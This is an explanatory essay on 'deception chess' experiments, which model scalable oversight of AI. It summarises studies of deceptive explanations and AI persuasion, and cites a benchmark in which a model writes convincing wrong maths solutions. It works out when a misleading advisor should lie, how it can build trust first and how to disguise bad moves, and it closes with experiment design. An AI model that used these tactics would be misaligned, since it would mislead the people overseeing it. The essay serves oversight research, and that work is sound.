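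Parfenova also found that mentioning a familiar chess idea makes it easier to tell which move an explanation supports, but that move is little more likely to be right. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanations, and Parfenova removed the moves from the text before asking the same model to guess which move each one supported. In endings with only kings and pawns, it guessed correctly 55 percent of the time when the explanation mentioned an idea typical of such endings, and 26 percent otherwise. The explained move was right 14 percent of the time with such an idea and 11 percent without one. Other models guessed far less well, so GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy may partly come from recognising its own preferences.

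The evidence on people comes from outside chess. Danry and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, ran an online experiment with 1,192 participants and 23,840 observations. An AI system told people whether news headlines were true or false, sometimes with an explanation. Wrong verdicts persuaded people more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones.

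A deceptive explanation may be more convincing than an honest one because its writer can choose whichever argument sounds best without being limited to the facts. The same should hold in chess, where the true reason for a strong move may be a long line that is tedious to read. However, a chess player can at least test the first few moves from the position in front of them, whereas someone reading a headline can't check what happened.

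*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The first column of numbers shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about something else. The second shows how much further the AI moved them.

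| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

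In the fourth experiment, the AI and professional canvassers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An advisee has to choose a move within minutes, so this decline offers little protection.

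The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12, and the groups that made more claims persuaded more. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters matched the limited AI while making only about five claims per conversation, judging by the reported increase.

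False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). The AI had instructions to persuade, not to deceive, and nobody warned people that their partner might be working against them. An advisee in a chess experiment would have that warning and would probably be less trusting.

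These results suggest writing a long justification with many claims, but the fixed debate suggests the opposite. There, the honest advisor's long line of moves put off a reader who had been leaning towards its side. Both may be true if people count claims they can't check as evidence but become suspicious when they try to check one and fail. A chess player can try to check every move in the text. If so, the misleading advisor would do best with several short claims that the advisee can quickly confirm and one judgment that they can't. A designer could test this by showing the same losing move to different groups, with a short justification for one group and a long one for another.

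## When should the advisor mislead, and what happened in full games?

A misleading advisor can use a good argument to get the advisee to play one losing move, but over a whole game it also has to decide when to recommend that move. If it does so too early, the advisee may stop trusting it. If it waits too long, the game may already be decided. While it waits, it still has to recommend moves, and good recommendations help the advisee win.

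### How much trust good advice should earn

Suppose that an honest advisor always recommends good moves, a misleading advisor recommends them 90 percent of the time, and the advisee can tell a good move from a bad one. If both types of advisor are equally likely at the start, then after *n* good recommendations in a row the probability that the advisor is honest is

1 / (1 + 0.9^n)

After ten good moves, 0.9^10 is about 0.35, so the probability is 74 percent. It depends heavily on how often the misleading advisor lies:

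| Misleading advisor's share of good advice | After 10 good moves | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 74% | 89% | 96% |
| 95% | 63% | 74% | 82% |

The bottom row covers an advisor that plans to lie only once or twice in a forty-move game. After thirty good moves, the advisee should still put the chance that the advisor is hostile at almost one in five.

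Real advisees learn less than this from good advice, because they can't grade every move. A plausible losing move looks good to them until the opponent refutes it. Honest advice also sometimes looks bad. If an honest advisor's moves look good 95 percent of the time instead of always, ten good-looking moves raise the probability of honesty only to 63 percent. One bad-looking move after that lowers it to 46 percent. In the simpler version, the same bad move would have proved the advisor hostile.

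The formula's most important assumption is that the lies come at random moments. If they did, the chance that the next recommendation is a lie after ten good moves would be 26 percent times 10 percent, or under 3 percent, and the advisee could follow it without much worry. But if a misleading advisor tells the truth on every routine move and lies at every critical one, it behaves exactly like an honest advisor on routine moves, so ten good routine moves are no evidence of which kind it is. The chance of a lie at the first critical moment is still 50 percent.

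Whether the advisee should follow the advice at that moment depends on how much they could gain or lose. In the earlier example with the hidden loser, the advisee's own choice was worth 0.55 on average, the best move 0.65 and the hidden loser 0.38. Following honest advice would therefore gain them 0.10, and following misleading advice would lose them 0.17. An advisee with no opinion about the move itself should follow the advice only if the probability of honesty is above 0.17 / 0.27, or 63 percent. They should follow it at 74 percent but not at 50 percent, so an advisee who treats routine good advice as evidence of honesty will wrongly follow the advice at the critical move.

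Some evidence suggests that supervising language models lower their trust when they are deceived often. In *LH-Deception* (2025), one model worked through a long series of tasks while a supervising model updated a trust score between −1 and 1 after each task. Models that deceived more ended up less trusted. DeepSeek V3-0324, with a deception rate of about 0.8, finished with a score below −0.75. Because this comparison is between different models, the ones that deceived more may also have lost trust by doing worse work in other ways. The result also provides little evidence about a deceiver that saves its lies for a few important tasks.

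### The doors game

Miller and colleagues use a small game to show when good advice can identify a friend. One of many doors has a great prize behind it, another has a small prize, and the rest have nothing. The game lasts two rounds. In each round, the advisor, who knows what is behind every door, suggests one, and then the advisee opens a door.

If friendly advisors aren't too rare, a friendly advisor suggests the great prize first and the advisee opens that door. After finding the prize, the advisee trusts the second suggestion and gets the small prize as well. A misleading advisor never gains by copying this, because it would give away the great prize for a chance to withhold the small one. An advisee who finds the great prize therefore knows that the advisor is friendly. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium because the two types of advisor act differently and the advisee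 can tell them apart, unlike in a pooling equilibrium.

Miller and colleagues then put a trap behind one door. It goes off only if the advisee opens that door second, and its harm far outweighs the benefit of the great prize. A misleading advisor now gains by guiding the advisee to the great prize first and then to the trap. A misleading advisor would copy anything a friendly advisor could do to earn trust for the second door, so no separating equilibrium exists.

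In an invented example, the great prize is worth 10, the small prize 3 and the trap −50, and there are so many doors that a random pick is worth about nothing. If the advisee always trusted an advisor that found the great prize, every misleading advisor would find it too, and the advisee would finish with −40. If the advisee never followed the second suggestion, misleading advisors would have no reason to give the prize away, and finding it would again prove that the advisor was friendly. If friendly and misleading advisors are equally likely at the start, the stable arrangement is for a misleading advisor to give up the great prize 6 percent of the time and for the advisee to follow the second suggestion one time in five. Finding the prize then raises the probability that the advisor is friendly to 94 percent, but following the second suggestion still has an expected value of zero, because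 the loss from the trap is so much larger than the gain from the small prize.

A chess game resembles the version with the trap. Only the final result counts, so one blunder on move 35 can cancel thirty moves of excellent advice. But Miller and colleagues warn that a misleading advisor who recommends strong moves to win trust may help the advisee reach a position so good that they win without further advice.

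This suggests that an honest advisor can signal its honesty by steering the game into a position so simple that the advisee will win it alone. A misleading advisor can't do the same without giving the advisee the win. Zane's rejected sacrifice in the first Deception Chess game, 30. f7, was advice of this kind. It failed as a signal because the others couldn't see that the resulting ending was won.

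### How much a few moves can change

Deceivers and cheats can both gain by influencing critical moves. One commenter in the online discussion of these games drew this comparison, saying that a top player benefits greatly from engine help in a few critical positions and can manage the other 90 percent of moves alone.

Daniel Keren measured this benefit in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*. Two copies of Stockfish, each set to a rating of 1500, played each other. A third copy at full strength, rated 3190, could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own. Keren compared three ways of choosing when to intervene, averaging each result over a million games.

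The simplest method was to intervene on randomly chosen moves. The second used a threshold. At each turn, the program sampled ten moves from the weak engine and ten from the strong one, and compared White's average expected score after each set. If the strong engine's moves were better by more than the threshold, White got one of them. For a single intervention, the best threshold was 0.205, about a fifth of a point. When White had several interventions, the program started with a lower threshold and raised it as they ran out.

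The third method compared acting now with waiting. Keren estimated how much a strong move now would change the final result if both weak engines then played on alone. He also trained a model on 100,000 games to predict the largest gain still to come if White waited. The program intervened when

gain from acting now ≥ predicted gain from waiting + a small margin.

White's average scores were:

| Engine moves allowed | Random moments | Threshold | Comparison with waiting |
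|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | not tested |
| 5 | 0.585 | not tested | not tested |

A single perfect move had no effect when played at a random moment, but at a well-chosen moment it did more than five perfect moves played at random. The methods that chose their moment never picked any of the first five moves. Their timing could still be improved, since the score for a single move rose from 0.705 to 0.743 when Keren let the program play out both the current opportunity and the next one and keep the better result.

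These scores come from engines, and people waste good positions more often than engines do. Keren compared human and engine games from positions that were equally favourable to White at the same point in the game. The humans scored about 0.08 less on average, and he suggests subtracting that amount when applying the results to people.

Keren tested only help, so these estimates for sabotage are inferred. If one well-chosen bad move hurt White as much as one well-chosen good move helped, it would lower White's score from 0.515 to about 0.33, and two would lower it to about 0.21. These figures assume that the advisee always obeys, as the cheat in Keren's games did. But an advisee can refuse, and at the invented 55 percent acceptance rate used earlier for the hidden loser, one attempt would lower the score only to about 0.41.

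Sabotage could do more damage than this, because most positions offer many more ways to play badly than to improve on a 1500-rated player's choice. A deceiver therefore needn't wait as long for an opportunity. But the deceiver needs a bad move that looks sound and an opponent who can refute it, and a human opponent will sometimes lose the advantage through a later mistake.

In the first column of results, five engine moves at random moments raised the score by only 0.07. This suggests that a misleading advisor can give good advice outside the critical positions without helping the player much. By the earlier calculation, such advice shouldn't earn much trust either, but an amateur often can't tell which positions are critical and may give the advisor credit for all of it.

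A misleading advisor can use Keren's rule for waiting if it adds the acceptance rate. It should recommend the losing move when

acceptance now × damage now ≥ the expected value of acceptance × damage at the best later chance.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the advisor could give misleading advice now that would do 0.25 of damage and has a 50 percent chance of being accepted, so the expected damage is 0.125. Ten moves of good advice would raise the chance of acceptance to 65 percent, and the next opportunity would do 0.30 of damage, so the expected damage would be 0.195. The advisor should wait if the game is certain to be still undecided by then. But if there is a 40 percent chance that it will be decided, the expected damage from waiting falls to 0.117, and the advisor should act at once.

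### The first game: a deceiver who waited too long

Zane published the report of the first full game, *Deception Chess*, on 3 November 2023. The advisee, Alex, played at roughly 800 to 900 on the US federation scale, and his three advisors at roughly 1500 to 1600. Zane was the honest advisor, and aphyer and Adam were the dishonest ones. Alex's opponent was Komodo 12, a program on Chess.com that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300 on the same scale. By the Elo formula, Alex would be expected to score about 0.09 points per game against Komodo without help, and an advisor would be expected to score about 0.98 against Alex.

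Somebody else assigned the roles at random and told each advisor their role in private. The two deceivers apparently didn't know they were on the same side, since by the end Adam was only 90 percent sure Zane was the honest one. The game had a three-hour limit and took about two and a half hours. Alex sent a screenshot after each move, and all four discussed the position in a shared chat.

The deceivers knew the opening better than Zane did and began by recommending good moves to avoid exposing themselves. Adam later suspected that he had exposed himself anyway on the seventh move, when he recommended Bb5 and the group rejected it as too risky. The engine rated Bb5 about as good as the move Alex played, so Adam may have given himself away with honest advice.

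Adam did the first real damage by recommending 17. d6, the pawn advance whose quiet refutation Zane had missed. According to the engine, White should have answered the refutation by retreating and giving up the pawn, but Zane proposed pushing it further with 18. d7, and Alex played it. Alex also noted that Adam had recommended 17. d6.

Four moves later aphyer made up the worry about 21. Qd5, and the worry turned out to be correct. The lie also included a claim that the move was probably a plot by Zane to help Black. It led Alex to play 21. Qd3 instead. With the lie, aphyer hoped to weaken Alex's play and win his trust, but only won his trust.

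By then Alex trusted aphyer a good deal. When Adam and Zane both recommended a move, aphyer said it was fine but mentioned a slight preference for another, and Alex played aphyer's move without telling anyone or waiting for the others to comment. Aphyer planned to be almost entirely honest, build trust and betray Alex later, but Komodo didn't last long enough. It had given away about a pawn and a half in the opening, then gave White another pawn with 28… f6 and made another mistake on the next move. According to aphyer, another 15 moves would probably have been enough to sabotage Alex. Aphyer only steered Alex towards slightly weaker moves, and thought Adam's more aggressive approach had worked better.

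Adam had the opposite problem. Around move 27 he began recommending Kh1, which moves the king one square into the corner. Everyone else thought it was terrible, but he kept recommending it until it became a running joke. Adam, who posts as AdamYedidia, explained afterwards that he couldn't back down because nobody had shown a concrete refutation and the others only felt that the move was bad. An honest advisor would know that the other two were liars and that Alex was much weaker, so giving in to their objections would have looked suspicious.

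He doubted that it made much difference, since Alex hardly trusted him by then. Another commenter suggested that he could have done what an honest advisor might do, which is to stand by the recommendation but offer an acceptable alternative to someone unwilling to play it. A misleading advisor could prepare that alternative in advance, and it could be another losing move.

Alex won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70 percent chance that aphyer was the honest advisor. He could be wrong about this and still win because he had tried to judge the moves rather than the advisors. As far as he could remember, he played only moves that at least one advisor had recommended. He treated agreement among all three as a strong sign that a move was good, and avoided risky positions even when most of the advisors favoured them. He felt he was playing better than he would have alone, because recognising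 a good move was easier than thinking of one.

*Deception Chess* treats the result as mildly encouraging. Alex was a clear underdog by rating, so the advice probably helped him on balance, even though two of his advisors were liars. But the ratings are rough, the opponent played badly, and the liars mostly told the truth for the first half of the game. Zane worried that an AI system would have far more than one or two opportunities to deceive people, and that a single success might be enough.

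The trust arithmetic explains little of this game. Alex accepted the damaging 17. d6 from the advisor he came to trust least, and the advisor he trusted most never did him much harm. Trust matters less when an advisee judges each move by how good it looks, and a deceiver should then concentrate on finding a bad move that looks good rather than on building trust.

The deceivers were also only human. In aphyer's view, the dishonest side played too badly for the game to be much evidence about a superhuman AI, and social deception might be one of the last skills in which AI surpasses people. In later persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems shifted opinions more than elite debaters did, which makes it less likely that this skill will come so late.

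### The second game: a novice short of time

The second game had a wider skill gap. Max, the advisee, was new to chess, while his three advisors were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Conor was honest, and Blake and Henri were dishonest. Max's opponent was Komodo 10, whose official rating of 1400 was somewhat inflated. The time limit was again three hours.

Max had Black and did well at first. White gave up a pawn on move 5, and Blake rightly encouraged him to take it. But Max had trouble with chess notation. On move 15, for example, the advisors suggested h6 and he played g6. On move 17, Conor strongly recommended exchanging queens, but Max followed Blake and Henri and moved a knight instead. He still reached an excellent position on move 22, with his knight attacking a rook in the corner.

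Blake told Max to take the rook. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was worried about the time and took it immediately, and White captured his queen. Max lost twelve moves later.

The move 22… Nxa1 was an obvious blunder because White could simply capture Black's queen. The two queens stood next to each other, so Black could have exchanged them first with 22… Qxf2 23. Rxf2 and then taken the rook. The filter for plausible losing moves would have rejected 22… Nxa1 immediately, but a hurried player with somebody urging him on still played it to win a free rook.

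Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake was lying. He may have become sure only when he lost his queen. But if he was sure before the move, he followed fatal advice from an advisor he distrusted, even though another advisor, whom he had less reason to doubt, objected. Under time pressure, a recommendation can work simply by drawing attention to a tempting move.

He had also misunderstood the rules and thought there was only one liar. With one liar among three advisors, any move that two of them recommend has at least one honest supporter, so it is sensible to side with the majority. That rule works terribly with two liars, because the two advisors who agree may both be lying. His choice on move 17, when Blake and Henri agreed against Conor, was consistent with the rule. Once Zane explained that there were two liars, Max correctly named Henri as the second with 90 percent confidence.

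Zane thought lack of time was the main cause of the loss. Max was often afraid to think for long in case he needed the time later, although the game took only a little over two of the three hours. Zane also thought the wider gap had helped the liars. Max couldn't follow calculations more than a move or two ahead, so the advisors argued about general strategy instead, and Conor found it harder to justify his moves in those terms. One commenter concluded more broadly that when the gap is too large, the weaker player can't judge who is right, because both sides can appeal to general rules and the answer depends on details of the position that the player can't assess.

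That may well be true of many positions, but it doesn't explain the losing move. Max could have checked 22… Nxa1 by looking one move ahead, and Conor had told him it was a blunder. The game is better evidence about haste than about the limits of a novice's understanding.

### Whether confusion spoils the result

Zane's report listed the confusion about notation and rules, along with the short time limit, as confounders, meaning factors that muddle what an experiment measures. A commenter disagreed. People who rely on AI systems for advice about making AI safe will also be confused, short of time and unsure of the rules, and they make errors in code and algebra all the time. Good advisors should anticipate such errors and prevent them, so an experiment should leave room for them. An honest advisor could have asked Max to stop for a few minutes and go over the notation. If fear of the liars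 kept Conor from asking, or kept Max from agreeing, that would be worth knowing too. (Conor and Zane did explain some of it during the game.)

Another commenter replied that a beginner who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even if every advisor were trustworthy, and that nobody would give a hard programming task to someone who had never written code, however good the help. The first commenter answered that people today may understand the problem of controlling a superintelligent system about as well as that person understands programming.

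Zane conceded that "confounder" was the wrong word for the time limit, which was part of the design, but thought a longer game would be a better model. Zane hadn't intended the trouble with notation, and still thought it a poor match for the real problem, in which people know their goal but may not know how to reach it.

The two sides want to measure different things. Confusion belongs in an experiment that tests whether a confused person with mostly hostile advisors can reach a good result. But it makes the harm done by deception harder to measure, because some of the errors would have happened with honest advisors too. Max's 15… g6 was one of these errors, since the advisors had agreed on a different move. He played 22… Nxa1 on bad advice, but his fear of running out of time also contributed heavily, and one game can't show how much each mattered.

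One commenter suggested an opponent weaker than the advisee, which would make a loss more informative. An advisee who loses to a stronger program may simply have been outplayed, but one who takes advice and loses to a weaker program was probably harmed by the advice. Another commenter wanted an opponent that sets traps, such as an easier version of the Leela bot that starts without its queen. Ordinary practice bots rarely set traps, so the deceivers have to talk the advisee into a mistake. Against a bot that does set them, the deceivers could just keep quiet about the danger.

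The experiment would benefit most from more games. A commenter proposed four to six games of 20 to 30 minutes each, in which the advisee would consult the advisors only at critical moments. Zane replied that giving, questioning and weighing advice takes far too long when each move must be made in under a minute. Another proposal was to play ten games in a row with a single advisor who has a secret goal, which would give a patient deceiver more time to use the trust it had earned. A full game may contain only about three lies, so single positions, like those in *AI debate*, yield more data per hour. Zane later suggested automating the experiment by giving all five roles to language models with access to chess engines of different strengths.

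## What checks show that people were misled and did not merely play badly?

When an advisee plays a losing move that an advisor recommended, deception is only one possible cause. The advisee might have played the same move alone, or might follow any recommendation without thinking. People can also play worse because suspicion makes them reject good advice, or because they are confused or rushed, as in the second Deception Chess game.

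### Comparison groups

An experimenter can separate the causes by giving the same positions to several groups of players and varying only the advice. One group gets none. The others get a strong engine's best move, a random bad move, a plausible losing move, the same losing move with a justification, or the recommendations of an honest but weaker engine. Here is an invented set of results:

| Advice | Played the recommended move | Same move in the unadvised group | Acceptance rate |
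|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 65% | 30% | 50% |
| Random bad move | 7% | 3% | 4% |
| Plausible losing move | 44% | 20% | 30% |
| Plausible losing move, justified | 64% | 20% | 55% |
| Weaker honest engine, mistakes only | 36% | 20% | 20% |

Comparison with the unadvised group excludes players who would have chosen the move anyway from the acceptance rate. The random moves measure how often players follow advice regardless of the move. If players also accepted those 30 percent of the time, filtering for plausible losing moves would have made no difference. Adding the justification raises the acceptance rate by 25 percentage points.

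Comparing the misleading advisor with the weaker engine shows how much the advisor gains by choosing its errors on purpose, which is 10 points here. For a fair comparison, the weaker engine's mistakes should do about as much damage as the selected losing moves. The experimenter should also count only the weaker engine's mistakes, because an honest advisor is sometimes right and a misleading one may never be. A model of human moves, set a few hundred rating points above the advisee, may be a better choice than a shallow engine, whose mistakes look odd to people.

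Everyone who gets advice should hear the same warning that it may be hostile. To measure how much the warning itself worsens play, the experimenter can add another group that gets honest advice and is told that it is honest.

A justification may also influence people even if it says nothing useful. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* compared empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", with useful ones, which pointed out, for instance, that a pawn attacked the king and a rook at once. During practice, the group with empty explanations scored higher than the group with none. In the later test, without help, it scored well below the group with useful ones. Yet the groups reported similar satisfaction and rated the explanations about equally informative. A chess experiment should therefore include an empty justification for the losing move, and should measure what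 people play instead of asking them how good the advice was.

An experiment on deception should avoid two features of that study. Each explanation briefly blurred the rest of the screen, which slowed the players who received one, and the score depended partly on speed. The analysis also excluded attempts that were unfinished, were slow or had more than ten mistakes, which cut the test data from 371 attempts to 208. Such exclusions could remove the people the advice misled most. The experimenter should set the exclusion rules in advance and not base them on how well people played.

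Researchers also need to report the results for good and bad advice separately. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* judged whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. Explanations improved their decisions overall because they followed correct advice more often, 74.6 percent of the time instead of 69.9, but they did not spot more of the wrong advice. When most advice is right, people can become more accurate just by following it more often, and researchers running a chess experiment with mostly honest advisors could easily mistake this for better judgment.

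Even honest advice can lose a full game. An engine's best move depends on accurate play afterwards, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that it can lead to positions people can't handle. If the honest advisor recommends such moves, the difference between honest and misleading advice will look smaller than it should. In their experiment, each player tried every kind of help, so that differences in skill between players didn't distort the comparison.

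### Whether people prefer advisors who agree with them

One commenter on the Deception Chess games proposed starting without deception. A player would first get help from an engine near their own strength, then from stronger ones, and finally from two engines without knowing which was which. The commenter wondered whether people might side with the worse advisor because it is closer to their level and so its advice matches their own views. If they do, some of what looks like successful deception is a preference for familiar moves.

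There is good evidence outside chess that people can prefer advisors who agree with them. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments with 360 people, who judged which of two boxes held more dots or when historical events had happened. Each person tried two computer-generated advisors and then chose between them. Without feedback, people leaned towards the advisor who tended to agree with them. When the choice was between an accurate advisor and an agreeable one, people who got feedback overwhelmingly picked the accurate one, while the choices of those who didn't varied widely. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports that, without feedback, people trusted most the advisors who agreed with them when they were already confident.

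This can be reasonable. Jaquiery and Yeung note that agreement is a sign of accuracy as long as advisor and advisee judge independently and the advisee does better than chance. Suppose there are two candidate moves and the advisee picks the right one 70 percent of the time. An advisor who is right 90 percent of the time will agree with the advisee in 66 percent of positions, while one who is right 60 percent of the time will agree in 54 percent.

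The designer of a misleading advisor looks for positions where players like the advisee go wrong. If the advisee is right only 30 percent of the time, the better advisor agrees with them in 34 percent of positions and the worse one in 46 percent. An advisee who trusts whichever advisor agrees with them more often would then choose the worse one, even though neither advisor is trying to deceive anyone.

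People don't always prefer an advisor that agrees with them, though. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people choosing an AI advisor preferred one that used their own values to argue for the option they hadn't chosen over one that shared their values and agreed with their decision. This may not carry over to chess, because those decisions were about values, where a second opinion has an obvious appeal.

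To test the commenter's idea, the experimenter can record each player's first choice of move and then show the player unlabelled moves from a strong and a weak honest engine. The most useful positions are those where neither engine recommends the player's own move. If players favour the weak engine only when it agrees with them, agreement is the likely cause. If they also favour it when neither engine recommends their move, its moves must appeal to them for some other reason.

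### Which positions to use

In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, a request for material for a planned follow-up to the games, Zane listed criteria for single positions. One move must be strictly better than all the others, and ideally it should decide the game. Most positions should require long-term judgment, because players can often verify a tactical solution once they see it, but the set could include a few unlabelled tactical ones. The advisors, rated about 2000 on the US federation scale, should almost always find the best move, while the advisee should be unable to.

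One respondent recommended studies, which are composed positions where one side must find the only path to a win or a draw, but admitted that most are "devilishly hard" even for a player rated 2000. Studies also depend on exact move sequences, so they don't suit Zane's preference for long-term judgment.

With an engine as advisor, the designer doesn't need to worry whether the advisors can solve the position, and can state the other criteria numerically. The best move should beat the losing move by at least 0.20 in expected score, a test that Willis's fixed debate would presumably have failed. The designer can use a model of human moves to check that strong players usually find the best move and that players at the advisee's level usually don't. The designer should also avoid positions where most weak players choose the losing move unaided. If 80 percent already play it, even a perfect deceiver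 can change the moves of only the remaining 20 percent.

Another commenter argued for using single moves that are unclear to weak players but that strong players agree on. Single moves are faster than full games, give a less noisy result per minute, and stop the advisee from judging advisors by how their earlier suggestions turned out. The commenter thought this kind of hindsight was unrepresentative of the problem the experiment is meant to model, but very valuable wherever people can get it. In the first game, Alex noted who had recommended the moves that left him in trouble, which he couldn't have done with single positions and no feedback.

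Some positions reveal little about an advisor's skill, even with a clear answer key. The commenter who proposed the engine comparison estimated that chess has about ten distinguishable levels, since ratings run from roughly 800 to 3500 and a gap of 300 points distinguishes two players reasonably well. If a game consisted of 30 equally important moves, a single move would distinguish only 10 / √30 levels, or a little under two. An advisee would then struggle to tell a good advisor from a mediocre one by a single recommendation. If a few critical moves decide the game instead, advisors look alike in most positions and very different in the critical ones, which is a reason to select the critical positions.

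The commenter who favoured single moves also worried that in chess, given enough time, advisors who disagree can play the position out against each other. The advisee then watches one side win and doesn't have to judge any arguments. Engines could do this in seconds. An experimenter can prevent it by limiting each line to, say, six single moves and choosing positions where the advantage takes much longer to show. In *AI debate*, Willis asked readers to try not to move the pieces, but then found that his fixed debate was too hard to follow that way and suggested an analysis board. Any limit must therefore still leave lines that players can follow.

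### Hiding the filter

Advisees who see twenty recommendations from the same filter may learn to recognise it. If every misleading move is an attack with a quiet refutation, a player can do well by rejecting attacks, without understanding any of the positions. The experiment would then understate how well deception works on someone without that practice.

The designer should make each visible feature equally common in honest and misleading advice. For the moves, these features include captures, checks, retreats and which piece moves. For the justifications, they include the number of words, the number of lines of play and the length of the longest line. For example, the designer can pair a sound attack with an unsound one that looks equally good in a shallow search, and give each a justification of about 80 words with two lines of four single moves. Half of the tempting moves should be correct.

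*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used this method for a different cue. The AI system assessed each car from its photographs and again from its specifications, and the two assessments sometimes conflicted. The experiment was designed so that three-quarters of the recommendations were correct whether the assessments agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no guide to which advice was right. People still followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed.

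Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, faced the same problem with wrong answers to school maths questions. They had a language model draft at least three wrong solutions to each question, check them for stylistic signs that they were wrong, and rewrite the best one in the format of the correct solution. They told the model not to leave out the step containing the error, because a careful reader might notice the gap, and not to give absurd answers, such as a negative height.

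A designer can check the matching by training a simple program to tell honest advice from misleading advice using only the surface features. The program should do no better than guessing on positions it wasn't trained on. The designer can also check whether advisees reject misleading moves more often late in the session than early on. If they do, and they have had no feedback, they may be picking up a pattern that the program didn't detect.

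Matching puts the deceptive advisor at a disadvantage, because a real deceiver could write as much as it liked. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, the AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when it had to match their length and speed. It makes sense to run the matched version first and then let both advisors write freely.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

Counting correct choices can give a misleading picture of how well people handle advice. Suppose three advisors in four are honest and an advisee obeys all of them. The advisee will be right 75 percent of the time without having judged anything. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore propose a measure called the agent score difference, which compares how far an advisor gets by arguing for the truth and by arguing for a falsehood:

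agent score difference = ln(p₁) − ln(p₂)

Here *p₁* is the probability the advisee assigns to the right answer after an advisor argues for it, and *p₂* is the probability the advisee assigns to the wrong answer after an advisor argues for that one. They come from separate trials, so they needn't add up to 1. A positive difference means that advisors are more persuasive when they are honest. The obedient advisee assigns both answers a probability of 1, so the difference is 0.

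In a hypothetical chess experiment, players choose between the best move and a losing one and state their confidence. Their confidence in the best move is 0.70 after honest advice, and their confidence in the losing move is 0.55 after misleading advice. The agent score difference is ln(0.70) − ln(0.55), or 0.24. If a better justification raises confidence in the losing move to 0.75, the difference becomes −0.07, so the agent scores slightly higher by lying than by being honest.

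These numbers need a baseline, since some positions favour the liar from the start. If unadvised players give the best move 0.40 and the losing move 0.60, the baseline is −0.41, so the advice in the first example helped a good deal even though its score of 0.24 is modest. The logarithm fails when somebody answers 0, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used another version. As printed, it simplifies to 2(p₁ − p₂), which gives 0.30 for the first example.

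In a test of the measure on 100 maths questions, the judge, the small model GPT-4o-mini, scored about 1.24 with no advice and between 1.37 and 1.42 after a debate between two advisors. With one argument and no questions, it scored 1.23, but when it could question a single advisor, its score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37. Asking questions apparently made this judge much easier to mislead. The test was small and used one weak model, but it is a good reason to compare chess players who can question their advisor with players who can't.

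An average can also hide a few positions where the lie works on nearly everyone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well, because a single failure may cause a disaster. In chess, this means reporting the score for each position.

### How many decisions are enough

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a warning lowers the acceptance rate from 50 to 35 percent. The usual approximation for the number of decisions in each group is

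n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.50 − 0.35)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 percent power, meaning it would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. The result is about 167 decisions per group, and a slightly more careful formula gives 170. Detecting a smaller effect takes far more decisions, nearly 1,600 per group for a fall from 50 to 45 percent.

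If a fifth of players start with the losing move, and so don't count towards the acceptance rate, each group needs about 213 decisions to yield 170 usable ones.

The calculation also assumes independent decisions, but one player's ten decisions are correlated because some people are more trusting than others. With *m* decisions per player and a correlation of *r* between them, the total must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For ten decisions and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9, so 170 decisions per group becomes 323, which takes 33 players.

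Positions also vary in difficulty. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people differed little in accuracy after adjusting for their background, but the cars differed a lot in how hard they were to judge. If people judged a typical car correctly 65 percent of the time, the reported spread implies about 42 percent for a car one standard deviation harder and 82 percent for one that much easier. Chess players probably differ more than car buyers do, but chess positions should still vary widely in difficulty. An experimenter therefore needs dozens of positions, and each should appear in every group.

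The two Deception Chess games fall far short of this. One win and one loss are compatible with a true winning rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. If each game contains about three lies, collecting 170 misleading recommendations would take 57 games, or more than 140 hours at two and a half hours per game. Testing the same number of recommendations on individual positions, at five minutes per position, would take about 14 hours.

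### What to tell the participants

Before they start, participants should know that some of the advice may be deliberately bad, how likely that is and how many advisors may be lying. They also need the usual consent information, including what the experimenter will record, how long the session lasts, what it pays and that they can stop at any time. The experimenter should also tell them not to use an engine. They shouldn't learn which advice is misleading or how the designer selected it.

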